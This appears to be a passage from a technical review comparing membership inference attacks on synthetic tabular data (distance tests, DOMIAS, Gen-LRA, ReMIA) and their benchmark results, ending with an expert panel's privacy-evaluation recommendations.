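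Diffusion models gave a similar result. The researchers trained ten TabDDPM models and ten ClavaDDPM models, which generate linked tables, and every release passed the distance test. They then tested 200 members and 200 non-members per model with an attack that had won a 2025 competition. Without access to the model, the attack identified more than 5% of members on most releases, and more than 10% on some, without wrongly flagging any non-members. An attack that guessed at random would rank ten or more of the 200 members above every non-member less than once in 1,000 tries.

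Some practitioners instead use the average distance as a continuous measure of privacy. Its correlation with attack success on the diffusion models ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, where a positive value means that releases farther from the training data leaked more. Each correlation is based on only ten releases, so it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the threshold attack. Suppose a release of 1,000 records contains ten near-copies of training records. The 5th percentile is roughly the 50th smallest distance, so ten very small ones barely move it. If an imprecise generator places the other records a little too far from real people, the release easily passes the percentile test. A threshold attack with a small τ would flag the ten copied people, because it compares members with non-members directly.

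The rare-value problem carries over, as does any leak confined to a few columns. It's unclear how often this matters, because Yao and colleagues didn't run a threshold attack on the same people. Their attack also differs from a pooled distance attack because it uses other features and learns a separate rule for each target. A per-record distance attack might have found some of the same leaks.

In Synth-MIA, Ward and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.225 across their synthetic datasets between an aggregate score for closeness to the training data and the highest AUC of any attack. They take a score of 0.5 to suggest a private release, but their training sets were several times larger than their reference sets. If the comparison used every record, this imbalance would push the score of a generator that leaked nothing well above 0.5, and it may have weakened the correlation.

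### Counting matches on subsets of columns

The attack that Yao and colleagues used on the older generators looks for matches on parts of a record. Houssiau and colleagues introduced its features in their TAPAS toolbox. For a target record t and a subset A of the columns, the feature is

Q_A = (number of synthetic records that match t on every column in A) / (number of synthetic records)

In the Malta example, the feature for country alone is 1/3 if the target was a member and 0 if not. The feature for age and sex together is 1/3 in both cases, so it carries no information about membership. A table with 15 columns has 32,767 possible subsets, so the attacker picks a random selection, computes their features for the shadow releases of a per-record design, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier learns which subsets' features depend on whether the target was a member, so the attacker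 doesn't have to guess in advance that country matters.

Houssiau and colleagues tested the features on MST, a differentially private generator that learns from noisy counts of values in single columns and pairs of columns. They set ε to 10 and used an unusually strong attacker, who knew 499 of the 500 training records and had to decide which of two people's records was the remaining one. Trained on 1,000 synthetic datasets and tested on 2,500, the attack had an AUC of 0.70. An earlier set of features by Stadler and colleagues, which summarises each synthetic dataset by its basic statistics, histograms and correlations, reached 0.63.

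The earlier features describe the whole release, of which one person is a small part, while the counts cover only records that resemble the target in some respect. The test used one target and one set of other records, so the gain of 0.07 may not be typical.

### Comparing the density of synthetic and real records

DOMIAS addresses a different weakness of distance, which is that ordinary people lie close to any release. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*. The attacker estimates how densely synthetic records lie around the target and divides by the density of real reference records there:

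score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x)

If an ordinary patient has a density of 0.020 in both datasets, their score is 1. An unusual patient with densities of 0.003 and 0.001 scores 3, which suggests that the generator produces too many records like theirs. Ranked by distance alone, the ordinary patient would probably look more like a member.

The ratio also doesn't depend on how the attacker encodes the data. Replacing income with its logarithm can change which synthetic record is nearest, but it multiplies both densities at a given income by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio.

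Van Breugel and colleagues show that Chen and colleagues' reference correction is a limiting case of this ratio. If the attacker estimates each density by averaging very narrow bell curves of width h, only the nearest record matters, and

log score(x) ≈ [d(x, R)² − d(x, S)²] / (2h²)

Wider curves use more of the surrounding records.

In tests on California housing data with the TVAE generator, DOMIAS beat the earlier attacks at every training-set size and training length. Most of the gain came from the reference records, and a more elaborate density estimator added less. On a private table of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, DOMIAS was more accurate against a small group on a particular blood-pressure medication than against patients in general. Most of the other attacks made this group look safer than average, because they treat a low density of synthetic records around a real record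 as a sign that it was not in the training data.

All the attacks did little better than chance when the training set was large, but van Breugel and colleagues warn that a low attack score should not be taken as proof of privacy. They also don't specify how to choose a threshold, so an attacker who wants to decide whether a record was in the training set still needs something like a shadow generator to set one.

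DOMIAS probably wouldn't detect the leak in the Malta example, because it still evaluates the record as a whole. One synthetic record that shares the country but differs in every other column adds little to the density around the target.

### Measuring a record's influence on nearby synthetic records

Gen-LRA, by Ward and colleagues, also uses reference records but asks a slightly different question. The attacker estimates the density of the reference set R, adds the target x to it, and checks whether the nearby synthetic records have become more probable. The score adds up the change over the k synthetic records nearest to x, with k = 10 by default:

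score(x) = sum over the k nearest s of [log p_{R+x}(s) − log p_R(s)]

Suppose R has m records and the density is an average of bell curves, where K(s − x) is the height at s of a curve centred on x. Adding x gives

p_{R+x}(s) = [m × p_R(s) + K(s − x)] / (m + 1)

so each term in the score is approximately

[K(s − x)/p_R(s) − 1] / (m + 1)

A synthetic record raises the score most when it is close to the target and in a region where real records are rare. With m = 999, a synthetic record at which K is 50 times p_R adds about 0.048, and one too far away for K to matter subtracts 0.001. Three records of the first kind and seven of the second give a total of 0.14, compared with −0.01 if all ten are far away. Summing over every synthetic record would add hundreds of small negative terms and hide this signal.

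Gen-LRA's advantage over a nearest-record distance attack depends on how exactly the generator copies. In Ward and colleagues' simulation with noisy copies, the two methods did about equally well when the copies were nearly exact. Gen-LRA did better at intermediate noise, where several synthetic records lay loosely around each member but none was a clear copy. With noise of 1 and every synthetic record a noisy copy, Gen-LRA found about 40% of members at an FPR of zero, roughly twice as many as the distance attack and four times as many as DOMIAS. At higher noise, every attack failed.

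### Telling two releases apart

ReMIA (Scassola et al., 2026) is a test for data holders that requires neither per-record shadow training nor a separate reference set.

```
ReMIA
1. Split the private data into T1, T2 and R,
   with T1 and T2 the same size.
2. S1 <- release from a generator trained on T1 and R
   S2 <- release from a generator trained on T2 and R
3. Train a classifier to tell S1 from S2,
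   until its AUC on those records reaches 0.99.
4. Report its AUC at telling T1 from T2.
```

The classifier is trained without the real records. If it can still predict which training set each one came from, the releases must carry traces of their own training data. In the Malta example, the classifier could learn that "Malta" appears only in S1 and so assign the target to T1, but one correct assignment would barely change an AUC over thousands of people.

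The table gives AUCs for the Adult dataset. The last two columns show per-record attacks that use subset counts, one on a person with a median vulnerability score and one on the most unusual person.

| Generator | ReMIA | DOMIAS | Per-record, median person | Per-record, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Synthpop | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
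| CTGAN | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Across all the datasets and generators, ReMIA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the attack on the median person but only 0.17 with the attack on the outlier. ReMIA therefore seems useful for estimating typical risk with little compute, but poor at estimating worst-case risk.

ReMIA scored above 0.5 in every repetition for 24 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, compared with 22 for DOMIAS and 3 for a distance measure. With four repetitions, a useless score centred on 0.5 would do this about one time in 16, or for about two of the 33 combinations, so the results for ReMIA and DOMIAS are well beyond chance. The distance results probably don't show how a threshold attack would have done. The distance measure's AUC for TabDDPM on Adult was 0.005, which in a membership attack would mean that members almost always lay farther from the synthetic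 data than non-members did. The distance figures make more sense as results of an aggregate test.

### No attack wins everywhere

Ward and colleagues have run three large benchmarks of attacks that don't require knowledge of the generator: Synth-MIA, the Gen-LRA paper and a 2025 study of ensembles (combinations of attacks). The table gives each method's mean rank by AUC, where 1 is best. Ranks are comparable only within a column because the number of methods differs between columns.

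| Method | Synth-MIA | Gen-LRA paper | Ensemble study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-record distance | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Distance with reference correction | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Data Plagiarism Index | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| DOMIAS | 5.2 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Gen-LRA | 4.0 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| Best ensemble | | | 3.7 |
| Rank expected by chance | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The ranking of the attacks changes from one benchmark to the next, even though the same research group ran all three. Gen-LRA came first in the paper that proposes it, second in Synth-MIA, and behind the plain distance attack in the ensemble study. The choice of datasets and generators may explain part of the difference. Even in its best benchmark, Gen-LRA came first on only about 40% of runs.

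Ranks can also make small differences look large. On the 100 runs with the highest AUCs, Gen-LRA had a mean AUC of 0.589, compared with 0.579 for the nearest-record distance attack. The difference was larger on the 100 runs with the highest TPRs at an FPR of zero, where Gen-LRA found 5.1% of members and the distance attack found 2.9%.

An attacker who doesn't know which method will work can combine several. The ensemble study covered 2,565 combinations of dataset, generator and seed. Its best ensemble averaged the attacks' scores, weighted by how often each attack had ranked first in the same benchmark. This weighting gave the ensemble a slight unfair advantage, but a simple majority vote did almost as well, with a mean rank of 3.7. A randomly chosen ensemble had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack on 90.6% of the synthetic datasets.

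The MIDST competition allowed attackers to train shadow generators, and the organisers supplied 30 ready-made ones per model. Shafieinejad and colleagues report the share of members that the best entries identified at a false positive rate of 10%. Random guessing would identify 10% of members at that rate.

| Attacker's access | Single table, winner | Single table, runner-up | Linked tables, winner | Linked tables, runner-up |
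|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | 25% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| Release and trained model | 46% | 39% | 35% | None named |

The organisers give no figure for a pure distance attack, so the competition doesn't show how far behind one would have been. But the runner-up on single tables without model access fed several Gower distances into a classifier, along with DOMIAS scores and the output of a shadow-model attack.

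### What distance attacks are still good for

Distance is quick to compute. In Synth-MIA, Ward and colleagues measured an average of 0.14 seconds per run for the nearest-record distance and 27 seconds for Gen-LRA. A per-record attack needs hundreds or thousands of generator training runs for each target.

The score also requires no knowledge of the generator. The five-step attack uses a shadow generator only to set τ. Houssiau and colleagues note that an attacker with a reasonable threshold from elsewhere, such as one that caps the false positive rate, does not need a shadow generator.

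Distance attacks work best against generators that copy their training records. RealTabFormer, a language model adapted to tables, often produces near-exact copies. It accounted for 42 of the 100 runs with the highest AUCs in the Gen-LRA paper, and much of the distance attack's good average there comes from these runs. Copying is also especially serious because a near-copy may expose a person's whole record as well as their membership.

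Distance adds information even when other attacks are available. In the ensemble study, the nearest-record distance had the highest AUC in 12.0% of cases, more often than any of the other 10 methods, including the ensembles. Removing it from the ensembles also tended to reduce their AUC more than removing any other single attack.

A sensible audit could start with a distance test and stop if the test finds a clear leak. If the test finds none, the data holder still needs to look for rare values and run attacks that examine parts of a record.

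### What the expert panel recommends

Pilgram and colleagues asked their 13 specialists to score a set of statements anonymously, review the others' scores, and score the statements again. After three rounds in 2024, the panel agreed on ten of eleven recommendations and was uncertain about the other, the proposed 0.2 limit for the relative F1 score. The panel consisted of technical experts and included no patients or ethicists.

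The recommendation most relevant here is that evaluators should not use stand-alone similarity metrics to report privacy. This rules out the aggregate test but not the threshold attack, because the panel exempts similarity measures that form part of a test of membership or attribute disclosure. (Attribute disclosure means inferring a sensitive value about someone, such as a diagnosis.)

The panel also advises basing these tests on the columns an attacker is likely to know, which the data holder must judge for each dataset. Evaluators should report results for individual releases as well as the average and variation across several releases from the same generator, so a single distance test on one release follows only part of this advice.

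The panel also recommends using membership tests only if membership would tell an attacker something new about a person from the same population as the training data, since the tests usually draw their non-members from that population. If the private data is a sample of cancer patients and the attacker already knows that the target has cancer, membership may reveal little. It could reveal much more about someone whose diagnosis the attacker doesn't know, but a test on cancer patients alone doesn't measure how often the attack would wrongly flag healthy people as members.

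The panel accepts ε as a measure of disclosure risk only when ε is close to zero, where the formal limit on any attack is tight. It recommends running the same disclosure tests on differentially private releases as on any others.
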